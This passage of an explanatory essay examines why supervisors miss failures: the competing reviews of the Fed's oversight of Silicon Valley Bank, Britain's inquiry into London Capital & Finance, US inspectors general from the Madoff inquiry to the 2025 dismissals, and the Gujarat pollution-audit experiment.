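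## Silicon Valley Bank: four reviews of one failure

One independent board decides the probable cause of an airliner crash in the United States, but the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 has had four major reviews. All four examine the same supervisor, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which is the American central bank and also oversees many commercial banks. The Fed's own staff wrote one, its inspector general wrote another, and GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, wrote a third. A consulting firm hired by the Fed is still working on the fourth. All four reviewers found that supervisors saw serious weaknesses at the bank and did too little about them. They disagree about why, especially about whether deregulation had made the Fed slow.

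### Thirty-one open findings

SVB served venture capital firms and the start-ups they fund. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised, and the bank put much of it into long-term, government-backed bonds. When the Fed raised interest rates in 2022, the bonds lost value while customers were drawing down their deposits.

On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling securities and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion on 10 March, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee. California's banking regulator closed the bank that day. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured because they exceeded the limit of $250,000 per customer. The government protected them anyway, and the FDIC first estimated the cost to the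 insurance fund at about $20 billion.

Fed examiners had foreseen much of this. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings (written instructions to correct a weakness), about three times the average for similar banks. In late 2021 examiners had criticised the bank's planning for a sudden loss of deposits. In the summer of 2022 they lowered their rating of its governance and began work on a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its weaknesses. They still had not delivered it when the bank failed about seven months later.

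Fed rules keep such findings confidential while a bank is open. This helps prevent runs, but it also meant nobody outside the supervisory agencies and the bank could ask why the findings remained unresolved.

### The Fed's review of itself

Three days after the failure, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision and the board member in charge of bank oversight, promised a review and said, "We need to have humility" (Sweet, Rugaber and colleagues, 2023, *Federal Reserve promises a ‘careful and thorough’ review*). He published the review on 28 April.

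Barr called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank", but he also harshly criticized the Fed. He wrote that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable SVB became as it grew, and that when they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. He released confidential supervisory documents with the review, so outsiders could check his account against them. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair at the time, welcomed the report as "self-critical".

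Barr also concluded that the Fed's 2019 "tailoring" rule and a shift in supervisory policy had weakened oversight by "promoting a less assertive supervisory approach". The rule implemented a 2018 law that eased requirements for mid-sized banks, and it loosened them for many banks with less than $250 billion of assets. Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, led the Fed's work on it.

This criticism combines two claims that need different evidence. One is about the rules for the bank. Under the pre-2019 rules, SVB would have had to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Barr's staff estimated that it would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, so the old rule might have forced it to act. But SVB could have complied by buying more long-dated Treasury bonds, which were losing value, so the rule would not necessarily have saved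 it.

The other claim concerns the examiners, who told Barr's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence than they used to before criticising one. The reviewers found no formal policy requiring this. Staff had inferred it from internal discussions and their colleagues' behaviour. Quarles had said in 2018 that changing the Fed's supervisory culture would be "the most consequential thing I do", which makes the inference plausible. But interviews after a disaster are weak evidence of what caused it, because a supervisor who acted too slowly has a reason to blame pressure from above.

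Barr also left out the embarrassing fact that Greg Becker, SVB's chief executive, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB. The Fed had promised an unflinching review, and Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called the omission "a flinch" in American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Fed rules keep such directors out of the supervision of individual banks, and nobody has shown that Becker influenced an examiner. Still, readers needed to know about his seat to assess whether the Fed was too close to the bank.

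### The inspector general and GAO

The Fed's inspector general had to conduct a material loss review because of the size of the loss. The office published its report on 25 September 2023, about six months after the bank closed. It is less independent of the Fed than GAO is, because the Fed's chair appoints the inspector general, but it had not supervised SVB or written the tailoring rule.

The inspector general concluded that the Fed's approach "did not keep pace with SVB's growth and complexity" and that examiners should have looked harder at the bond portfolio as interest rates rose. In a February letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal noted that the office had also named the tailoring rule as a key reason. Because the inspector general had no regulatory programme to promote, this finding supports Barr's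 view more than his own staff's report can.

GAO's March 2024 report examined both SVB and Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, and focused on how supervisors move from criticising a bank to acting against it. It found that the Fed's procedures for this step were unclear and lacked measurable criteria, and recommended more specific ones. It also repeated an old suggestion that Congress require early action when a bank shows warning signs other than low capital. Such a rule could have applied to SVB, which still counted as well capitalized shortly before it failed.

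Slow escalation was a problem long before Quarles joined the Fed. In 1991, GAO had already urged bank regulators to act more promptly and forcefully. In a later letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published in July 2026, Warren wrote that two of the three government reviews had blamed deregulation, which leaves GAO's as the exception. GAO mainly asked a different question, so its silence on deregulation does not mean it found deregulation harmless.

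### Bowman's case for an outside review

Michelle Bowman joined the Fed's board in 2018 and voted for the tailoring rule in 2019. In her June 2023 speech *Responsive and Responsible Bank Regulation and Supervision*, Bowman (2023) complained that the Fed had published Barr's review as a report of the whole board although it was "the product of one Board Member", and that other members could not contribute to it or review it before publication. She said Fed supervision staff had written it quickly, with a narrow scope and a limited number of interviews with people it did not name. In October she added that the reviews by the Fed and its inspector general had not reached "entirely consistent conclusions" (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed’s Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response*, 2023).

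These are serious objections. Supervisors reviewed other supervisors under the direction of the official responsible for all of them, and they finished in about six weeks. Klein agreed that an outside review was worth having. The inspector general and GAO later provided some of the independence Bowman wanted.

Bowman became vice chair for supervision in 2025, and by January 2026 she had hired Starling Trust Sciences, also known as Starling Advisory Group. Starling studies behaviour in organisations and sells risk management software. Its founder, Stephen Scott, told American Banker that the existing record lacked the perspective of SVB's officials. He said he had interviewed several of the bank's independent directors and was focusing on "problems, not people".

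### What Starling has found so far

Bowman announced the initial findings in London on 18 September 2026. She said that the Fed's supervisory staff "knew, or should have known" about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022 (quoted in Liezel Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). Starling blamed a "long-standing culture of risk aversion". Examiners thought doing nothing was safer for them than acting and being wrong, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide.

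This is close to Leaver's model, in which regulators lean towards lenient mistakes, which usually stay hidden. At SVB the lenient mistake became public because the bank failed. Barr's reviewers described much the same reluctance among staff. They traced it to pressure that grew under Quarles, whereas Starling considers it much older. Researchers could help settle which is right by comparing how long findings stayed open, and how often supervisors escalated them, at many banks before and after 2018.

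Bowman rejected deregulation as the cause. "The delays in supervisory action were not caused by the regulatory tailoring mandate," she said, and she noted that Quarles had stepped down as vice chair in October 2021, before the bank's problems became most apparent. But even if Congress's mandate didn't slow examiners, looser liquidity rules could still have weakened the bank. Quarles's departure proves little, because staff can keep habits they learned under a former official.

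Starling did bring new evidence on social media, which several officials had blamed for the speed of the run. In a review of its own oversight of SVB, California's banking regulator, the DFPI (2023), had listed social media as a factor. Starling commissioned an analysis from Charles River Associates, another consulting firm, which found that 96% of the related social media activity came after SVB's failure was inevitable. The count may miss private messages between investors and the companies they fund, but it is better evidence than a general impression that many people were tweeting.

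Starling based most of the September findings, though, on material that was already available. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) described this first instalment as an assessment of the three government reviews. Starling had therefore reinterpreted a record from which Barr and the inspector general had drawn a different conclusion about tailoring. The Fed did not release the full report when Bowman spoke, and Starling's other co-founder, Erich Hoefer, said the firm could not share it "unless and until authorized by our client".

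The second of four planned reports followed on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026), Bowman told Congress that Starling now found that supervisors had taken substantial action but had not solved the bank's problems. Starling attributed this to divided authority between the Fed's board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks. Of the four people who had held the vice chair's post or done its work, three thought the post carried executive authority over supervision and one thought the authority was shared.

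The emphasis had changed since September, when Bowman summarised the findings as a failure to act. The later account fits the 31 open findings better, because examiners had written many criticisms of the bank but had not made it respond. Starling expects to issue its final report in early 2027, followed by assessments from independent experts and policy recommendations, according to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026).

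| Review | Author | Access | Time after the failure | Explanation for slow supervision | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, April 2023 | Fed supervision staff, under Barr | Internal records and a limited number of interviews | 7 weeks | Poor judgment by staff; tailoring; pressure to go easier on banks | Becker's seat on the San Francisco Fed's board |
| Inspector general, September 2023 | An office inside the Fed whose head the Fed's chair appoints | Internal records, under a legal duty to review | 6 months | Supervision that did not keep up with the bank's growth; tailoring | Comparison with the other banks that failed that spring |
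| GAO, March 2024 | Auditors working for Congress | Records of the agencies that supervised SVB and Signature | 12 months | Unclear procedures for escalating problems | Any finding that deregulation was a cause, by Warren's count |
| Starling, September 2026 onwards | A consulting firm that Bowman hired | Earlier reviews, interviews with volunteers, SVB's directors | 3½ years to first findings | Risk aversion; divided authority | The accounts of several former Fed employees, who declined interviews |

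### The dispute over Starling's independence

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had objected months before Starling reported. In the February letter, she and her colleagues told Bowman that the review might be a publicly funded effort to shift blame away from deregulation that Bowman had voted for. They asked whether Bowman had withdrawn from choosing the contractor, whether other firms had competed and how much the work would cost. They later wrote that she had not answered by June.

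The June letter, also published by the Senate Banking Committee, focused on Quarles. He had chaired a Starling report on bank supervision published that April and written its opening letter. He had also given the firm an interview in 2023 and spoken at a Starling event in 2024. The senators concluded that Starling was unlikely to blame policies that "a prominent former policymaker affiliated with the firm" had designed and its client had supported. They had no evidence that Quarles was taking part in the SVB review, and asked Bowman about Quarles's role and any financial relationship.

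Starling's advisers also include Gary Cohn, an economic adviser to President Trump in his first term, and William Dudley, a former president of the New York Fed. Some ties are hard to avoid, because firms that know enough about bank supervision to review the Fed usually know people who have run it. Quarles is a special case because one question under review was whether his policies had contributed to the failure.

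Bowman had also given her own view of the failure before Starling reported its findings. Two weeks before Barr's review appeared, she said the bank failures were not an indictment of the regulatory system (Lang, 2023, *Fed's Bowman says bank failures not indictment of broader regulatory regime*). In June 2023 she said she had seen no "compelling evidence" that tailoring was to blame. In March 2026, six months before Starling's first findings, she called the collapse "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" in a television interview about the outside review (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*).

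Dennis Kelleher, head of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, predicted in American Banker that the report would support Bowman's view. The September findings largely did. Bowman may have been right in 2023, but the findings would have been more persuasive if someone without a position on tailoring had chosen the author. Another reason for caution is that Starling specialises in organisational culture, so it is likely to look for causes there.

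The firm also lacked the NTSB's power to compel people to answer, and Scott said that more than one and fewer than ten former Fed employees had refused to take part. In her July letter, Warren asked the Fed's inspector general to investigate the contract, citing press reports that Starling had trouble reaching former officials and getting documents. The firm had reportedly won an extension from July to October, asked for another to January 2027, and wanted the Fed to help with legal costs if Congress questioned it.

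After the September speech, Warren called the findings "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* (Appel, 2026) argued that decisions by the Fed's own board had made the failure possible. Law360's *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access* reported that Warren later asked who had let some outside experts see the report early and how the Fed had chosen them. Bowman has said throughout that the exercise is "not about assigning blame".

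### Admitting somebody else's mistake

The Fed could hardly have kept quiet about its supervision of SVB. The bank's collapse was front-page news, and the law required the inspector general to review the Fed's role. Exposure was nearly certain, so admitting mistakes made sense for almost any supervisor. Officials could still choose which part of the failure to emphasise and whose decisions to blame.

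Barr took office as vice chair in July 2022. Criticising the policies of 2018 to 2021 did him little harm and strengthened the case for the tighter rules he wanted. But he was in charge for most of the seven months that supervisors spent on the undelivered agreement. His review disclosed this delay, along with documents that embarrassed his own staff, so some of its disclosures damaged both the Fed and him. It disclosed least about what he could have done himself between July 2022 and March 2023.

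Bowman emphasised March 2022, when the vice chair's post was vacant between Quarles's departure and Barr's arrival. Barr held the post for most of the following year. A review that starts in March 2022 criticises staff, the Fed's structure and, by implication, Barr, but gives little attention to the 2019 vote. Bowman was a board member the whole time, though the vice chair has the main responsibility for supervision.

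Each official was therefore candid about the Fed but said little about their own decisions. Readers can correct for this by giving more weight to admissions that hurt the person making them. By that standard, the most reliable parts of Barr's review are the accounts of delay in late 2022. Starling's most useful findings would be any that count against tailoring or against the changes Bowman has made since taking charge.

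The dispute has practical consequences because Bowman has cut the board's supervision division by about 30%. Barr's staff reported that the Fed's supervisory workforce shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, which suggests that a lack of staff contributed to the supervisory failure. A smaller division with clearer lines of command might act faster if Starling is right that committees and unclear authority caused the delay, but the Fed may now miss more problems at banks if understaffing was the larger cause.

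In response to Starling's findings, the Fed also began requiring examination teams to send supervision leaders a monthly report of any matter where the teams were unsure whether to act. Bowman saw the findings as support for new reporting practices (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). The change is sensible whoever is right about 2019. It creates a dated record of doubts before anyone knows how they will turn out, which a later investigator could use to see who knew what. Senior officials also lose the excuse that the examiners never mentioned the problem.

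### Britain's duty to investigate regulatory failure

In the United States, whether a bank's supervisor must face a review depends on the size of the loss to the insurance fund. Britain's Financial Services Act 2012 instead requires an investigation when the regulator itself may have failed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, must investigate and report to the Treasury when it appears to the FCA that events show a significant failure to protect consumers and that a serious failure in the regulatory system or its operation contributed to those events. A similar duty applies to the Bank of England's supervision of banks and insurers.

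Parliament passed the Act after a dispute over the Royal Bank of Scotland, which the government rescued in 2008. In December 2010 the regulator at the time announced the end of its inquiry into the bank in a statement of about 300 words. It produced a full report a year later, only after public criticism, and included an account of its own supervision.

The phrase "appears to the FCA" weakens the duty, because a regulator that wants to avoid an investigation can decide that nothing serious went wrong. The Act therefore also lets the Treasury order an investigation. The Treasury used this power for London Capital & Finance, a company that borrowed from the public at high interest by selling "mini-bonds", which could not be resold. About 11,600 people had invested £237 million when it collapsed in January 2019. An American-style trigger would not have applied, because the company was not a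 bank and had no insured deposits.

The FCA's board asked for an independent investigation, and the Treasury ordered it in May 2019. The FCA then appointed Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired appeal court judge, with the Treasury's approval. The FCA thus helped choose its own investigator, as the Fed did with Starling. But Gloster had no previous involvement in the policies she was investigating, and the Treasury published her full report in December 2020, less than a month after she delivered it.

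Gloster found that the FCA had not supervised the company effectively. The FCA had authorised the company in 2016 for activities it barely carried out, and the company then advertised that status to sell bonds that the FCA did not regulate. Staff looked at the regulated part of the business and paid too little attention to the rest. They repeatedly made the company correct misleading advertisements without asking what the pattern meant. When members of the public phoned with suspicions of fraud, some call handlers reassured them. A financial adviser had already sent the FCA a detailed warning in 2015.

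Limited training and a narrow view of the job explain these misses better than concern for reputation does, since many staff did not recognise what they had been told. Reputation became more important once Gloster had a draft. She disclosed that she had refused requests to delete references to the responsibility of identifiable individuals. Andrew Bailey had run the FCA from 2016 to 2020 and was by then governor of the Bank of England. He told members of Parliament that he had not asked her to remove his name, and had wanted her to distinguish responsibility for the organisation from personal culpability.

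The FCA apologised and accepted all nine of Gloster's recommendations to it. The Treasury set up a compensation scheme that covered 80% of what eligible investors had put in, up to £68,000 each. Taxpayers funded the scheme, which the government estimated would cost about £120 million.

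## Inspectors general: the Madoff inquiry, airport tests and the 2025 dismissals

Inspectors general produced much of the public record on IndyMac, the 737 MAX and Silicon Valley Bank. Because they work inside the agencies they audit, they can read files that outsiders don't see. But the president or the agency they investigate can dismiss most of them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed 18 in one night.

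### The Inspector General Act of 1978

Before 1978, audit staff in many departments worked for the officials whose programmes they audited. A Senate committee called this an "inherent conflict of interest", and Congress responded with a 1978 Act that created 12 inspectors general. There are now 70, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), and the Act governs 63 of them.

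The president nominates the inspectors general of the large departments, and the Senate confirms them. The heads of smaller bodies, such as the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), appoint their own. In both cases, the law requires a choice based on integrity and ability, "without regard to political affiliation".

An inspector general can hire staff independently, take sworn testimony and demand documents, and has a right to the agency's records. The agency head can block an audit only in some cases involving national security. Agencies have still disputed the right to records. In 2015 Justice Department lawyers argued that the Act's phrase "all records" did not cover every record. John Roth, then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), called that conclusion "absurd on its face" in *Statement of John Roth* (2015). Separate rules on matching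 data had made his office wait 18 months for permission to compare a list of 900,000 airport workers with a terrorism database. The comparison found 73 people with terrorism-related codes who held active credentials. Congress strengthened access to records and eased the matching rules in 2016.

Inspectors general report both to the agency head and to Congress. They summarise their work twice a year, and the agency head must send the summary to Congress within 30 days. The agency head may add comments but cannot change it. The limit is seven days for reports of "particularly serious or flagrant problems". Most inspectors general must also post each audit online within three days of giving the agency the final version. An agency head can therefore dispute a report but cannot lawfully suppress it. The agency can still reject the recommendations.

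The Act gives inspectors general much less protection against removal. The president can remove those he appoints without proving misconduct or poor work. Since 2008 he has had to give Congress 30 days' notice, and a 2022 law requires the notice to include a "substantive rationale". At an agency run by a board or commission, two-thirds of the members must agree to a removal.

### Why the SEC missed Madoff

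Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme. He told clients that he earned them steady profits by trading shares and options, but he paid their withdrawals with other clients' deposits. He confessed in December 2008. Within days the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, asked the agency's inspector general, David Kotz, to find out why the SEC had dismissed earlier allegations against Madoff.

Kotz's office searched about 3.7 million emails, questioned 122 people, and hired a contractor to restore emails that the SEC's faulty backups had lost. It finished a report of more than 450 pages in under nine months. Kotz (2009) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992.

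Some were specific. One complainant wrote in 2000, 2001 and 2005. "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", the 2005 version, listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". In 2003 a hedge fund manager pointed out that nobody else could reproduce Madoff's returns, which had shown no relation to the stock market for over ten years. In 2004 SEC examiners at another firm found emails in which its employees worked out that Madoff could not be trading the options he described, because too few were traded on the exchanges. Another informant warned that Madoff kept two sets of records.

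The SEC examined Madoff's business three times and investigated it twice.

| SEC work | What prompted it | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Examination and investigation, 1992 | Suspicion that an associate of Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme | Staff made sure the associate's clients got their money back but did not ask whether Madoff had taken it from other clients; they obtained trading records from Madoff instead of from the independent depository |
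| First of two examinations, 2004–05 | The hedge fund manager's complaint | Examiners drafted a request for independent trading data but never sent it, because the data would take too long to review |
| Second of two examinations, 2004–05 | The emails found in 2004 | A financial institution replied that it had no trades for Madoff's account in the period; the official who received the reply did not follow it up, and the examiners said they never saw it |
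| Investigation opened in 2006 | The 2005 complaint | Staff turned down the complainant's offers of more evidence and worked mostly on whether Madoff should register as an adviser; they learned that he held no options on a date they had asked about, and stopped there |

In every case, the staff could have exposed the fraud by confirming Madoff's trades with somebody other than Madoff. They caught him in contradictions, asked him to explain them and accepted his answers. The two examinations of 2004–05 overlapped, and neither team knew of the other until Madoff mentioned it.

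Kotz found incompetence but no corruption. No one who worked on the cases had a financial or other improper connection to Madoff that influenced the work. An SEC official had a romantic relationship with Madoff's niece, whom he later married, but Kotz did not find that it affected the examinations or that senior officials had interfered. He blamed inexperienced staff, poor planning and a narrow focus on lesser offences. Insurance Journal reported that he also criticised staff for resisting whistleblowers' efforts to expose Madoff. Deference is harder to rule out than bribery, because Madoff had served on SEC advisory committees and may have seemed too respectable to commit fraud.

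Hindsight only partly excuses the SEC. Before 2008, several private firms with no power to demand documents had looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. Other investors trusted Madoff, but some did so because he told them the SEC had examined him. Kotz found that this persuaded hesitant clients to invest, which left them worse off than if the SEC had never examined him.

Neither the SEC's staff nor its inspector general knew before 2008 that the agency had missed anything, so concern for its reputation does not explain its silence. Congress had created the inspector general's office in 1988, before the first complaint arrived, but the office began its inquiry only after Madoff had confessed. An agency that wants to learn of its misses earlier has to search for them.

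### Fake bombs at airport checkpoints

The DHS inspector general has run planted-fault tests at airports, in which testers hide known faults and measure how many the overseer misses. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of DHS, screens passengers or oversees their screening at about 450 American airports. In *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016), then the inspector general, told the Senate that his office had carried out eight audits since 2004 in which undercover staff tried to get past TSA security.

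In June 2015 ABC News reported that airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. In one, an undercover tester set off a metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. Officials confirmed the figures to CNN while the inspector general's office was still writing its report, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. A DHS spokesperson said the numbers in such reports never look good.

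The miss rate was about 96%. If the 70 tests fairly represented attempts of this kind, the true rate was probably between 88% and 99%, so luck cannot explain such a bad result. But the miss rate does not show that 96% of all weapons get past screeners, because the testers chose what to carry and where to hide it.

Roth told a House committee in November 2015 that the testers were auditors without special training. They tested the whole checkpoint instead of a single machine at eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners. The results were consistent at every airport. Roth blamed the equipment, TSA's procedures and human error, and said his staff had found "layers of security simply missing".

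He could not give the number of tests or the miss rate, because the results were secret. The DHS Office of Inspector General's public summary, *Covert Testing of the Transpiration [sic] Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), also omits the names of the airports. It mentions that the report makes one recommendation but does not describe it. Without the leak, the public would have learned only that Roth considered the results "disappointing and troubling".

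Roth said the DHS secretary summoned TSA's senior managers within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results and ordered a plan to correct the problems. The department then changed TSA's leadership, training, operations and policy, though Roth could not describe most of the changes in public. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the June disclosure had led to the removal of TSA's acting head.

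It is hard to tell how much of this was due to publicity. Roth said the secretary's response began with the confidential results, not the news reports. But earlier confidential results had achieved much less. In 2014 his office found that TSA was no better at screening checked baggage than in 2009, despite having spent over $550 million in between. Roth said TSA had resisted oversight for years, and he hoped the days of "sweeping its problems under the rug" were ending.

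TSA has good reason to keep secret how the testers got through, since terrorists could copy their methods. It has less reason to hide the overall miss rate. A very high rate might encourage an attacker, but it wouldn't show them how to get through, and the danger should shrink once TSA has fixed the weakness. Roth himself thought TSA was right to classify the results. Secrecy also spares TSA a yearly headline about its failures, and outsiders cannot tell which reason matters more.

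After a later round of tests, when David Pekoske led TSA, the inspector general made eight recommendations. TSA accepted the findings, and a member of Congress reminded colleagues that what they heard in a briefing "must remain classified", according to International Airport Review. The official results of that round are also secret, so the public cannot use them to judge whether the 2015 changes worked.

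### The dismissals of January 2025

President Trump dismissed 18 inspectors general on 24 January 2025, four days into his second term. Among Cabinet-level agencies, only the inspectors general at the Justice Department and DHS kept their jobs (Cornett, 2025, *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump*). Some reports give 19 dismissals because the 18 officials covered 19 agencies, as House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) counted them.

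Trump gave Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the reasons that the law requires. He told reporters that "some people thought that some were unfair" or were not doing their jobs. CBS News reported that senators asked him for an explanation and had received no answer by September.

In February the White House also dismissed Paul Martin, the inspector general for the US Agency for International Development. He had just published a report on the potential consequences of dismantling the agency. American Oversight, which is suing over government records and opposes the dismissals, says in *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General* that he too was given no reason. The timing suggests retaliation more strongly than in the January cases, when the president removed nearly everyone at once, regardless of what they had written.

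Eight of the dismissed officials sued. The Justice Department argued that the president may remove an inspector general "at any time and with no preconditions", because the Act covers notice to Congress in a separate sentence, according to an Associated Press story carried by TribLive. The dismissed inspector general of the Department of Transportation sided with the president, arguing in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (Soskin, 2025) that the Constitution makes removal at will the overwhelming default.

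In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals broke the law, writing "That much is obvious" (The Washington Times, 2025). But she did not reinstate anyone. A court orders reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, and Trump could have sent Congress the notice and dismissed the inspectors general again 30 days later. She held that losing those 30 days of work was not irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She refused both a temporary and a permanent order, and did not decide whether Congress may limit the president's power to remove such officials, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

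The notice rule can therefore only delay a removal, and in this case it did not delay it. Congress could allow removal only for a stated cause such as neglect of duty, as it already does for the Postal Service's inspector general. Critics reply that this would also protect incompetent inspectors general. The Congressional Research Service says a recent Supreme Court ruling, Trump v. Slaughter, has left it unclear what limits Congress may still place on removal.

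### Inspectors general in 2026

The offices have lost staff and issued fewer reports since the dismissals. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that inspectors general in Cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and 25% fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than the average for 2020 to 2024. By May 2026 the average office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. The Treasury's office, which had exposed the backdating at IndyMac, had 31% fewer staff and issued 55% fewer investigative reports.

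The Partnership, a nonprofit that has criticised the president's treatment of federal workers, counted reports without judging their quality. Its figures also cannot separate the effect of the dismissals from that of the government-wide staff cuts. The three offices with the deepest cuts had the steepest falls in investigative reports, so staff shortages may explain much of the decline. Government shutdowns also delayed some work. The DHS office, whose head was not dismissed, took nine months to release one of its half-yearly reports, about five months longer than the law allows.

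Some evidence suggests that inspectors general have also become less willing to criticise. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a left-leaning research group, found that few had published investigations of alleged misconduct by the administration in its first nine months, and gave fear of retribution as one possible reason. Investigations often take longer than nine months, so this is weak evidence by itself. But 11 current and former employees told NOTUS (*From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*) that some of the new inspectors general had promoted the president and his appointees. Several offices still had no Senate-confirmed head in August 2026. An acting head who wants the permanent job has a reason to avoid offending the people who decide who gets it, although many acting heads are career auditors with the same legal powers.

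In September 2025 the White House budget office also withheld money from the council that inspectors general share. For more than a month the public could not use the council's website of reports or several online forms for reporting fraud. The budget office released money in November. According to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026), the president's budget for 2027 would give Cabinet inspectors general 12% less on average than they received in 2024, although Congress has so far declined to make such cuts on average.

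Kotz and Roth were able to write severe reports because superiors who had the power to remove them chose not to use it. The events of 2025 make the next inspector general less likely to rely on that restraint. The danger is that inspectors general will avoid decisions that attract complaint, as officials do in Leaver's model. An inspector general can lose the job over a published report, but nobody notices an inquiry that the office never opened. Counts of published reports will not reveal such choices, especially while the offices are also losing staff.

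### Whether exposure improves an agency

Exposing an agency's failures is useful mainly if the agency does better afterwards. In April 2010, the SEC's inspector general revealed that 33 employees and contractors at headquarters and six of the 11 regional offices had been viewing pornography at work. The scandal was unrelated to how well those offices caught fraud, so it is an unusual test of how an agency reacts to embarrassment itself.

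In *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the accounting scholars James Blann and Roger White compare the six implicated regional offices with the other five from 2008 to 2013. In the quarter when the scandal broke, the implicated offices opened about 145% more investigations of public companies than expected, or roughly five each instead of two. The same thing happened a year later, when a judge forced the SEC to name the offices. The public could not see these investigations at the time, but the SEC's leaders could, and Congress could pressure them. Blann and White conclude that the offices were trying to satisfy their superiors.

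Both increases lasted only a quarter. The offices also completed more serious accounting cases, but those usually take years, so the staff had probably sped up work already under way. Staffing at the implicated offices fell by about 5.5% after the public learned their names, as more people left and fewer joined. The study covers 11 offices and one scandal, and it does not measure the quality of the extra investigations, which would be of little use if examiners handled them as they handled Madoff.

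Longer-term evidence is less encouraging. Boon, Wynen and Verhoest followed 34 American agencies from 1998 to 2010 and measured how favourably members of Congress viewed them. When an agency's reputation worsened, or swung quickly between good and bad, its managers tended to take decisions away from their staff, add formal procedures and restrict the flow of information. Restricting information is a particular problem in an overseer, because its managers depend on junior examiners to tell them what the agency has missed.

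Some formal requirements are useful, though. After the Madoff inquiry, Kotz was considering about 40 recommendations to the SEC, most of them for new procedures, written plans or training. One would require examiners to confirm a sample of trades with an independent party whenever someone alleged fraud. Another would require the SEC to record who decided whether to act on each complaint, and why. These records would mainly help later inquiries, but the check on trades could have exposed Madoff in 1992.

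## Auditors paid by those they audit: the Gujarat experiment and company accounts

From 2009 to 2011, four economists tested independent checks on private pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They had a second team repeat some of the auditors' measurements and also changed who chose and paid the auditors. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

### Why a paid auditor may look away

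A company usually chooses and pays the third-party auditor that checks it. An auditor who writes a damaging report may lose that client, and one with a reputation for strictness may lose others. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that such an auditor has a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Its customers, unlike a public regulator's audiences, may reward it for missing problems.

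Some clients don't want a lenient auditor, because investors trust a company's accounts more if a respected firm has checked them. A large audit firm also has a reason to be strict, since it can lose many clients over one scandal. But research on credit ratings, which companies also buy, suggests that these incentives don't fully prevent leniency. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of ratings from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies disagreed more about companies that could bring the first agency more business.

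### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, plants that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor to measure their air and water pollution in three seasons. The auditor reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's regulator.

The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants said they paid 24,000 on average, and some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, auditors were probably inventing some of their readings. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use, so it gave them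 only a cursory review. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up, but the court refused.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

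Under the new rules, a second random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit, regardless of what the auditor reported. Engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by repeating them at the same places in the plant, usually within about ten days. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where the next one would be.

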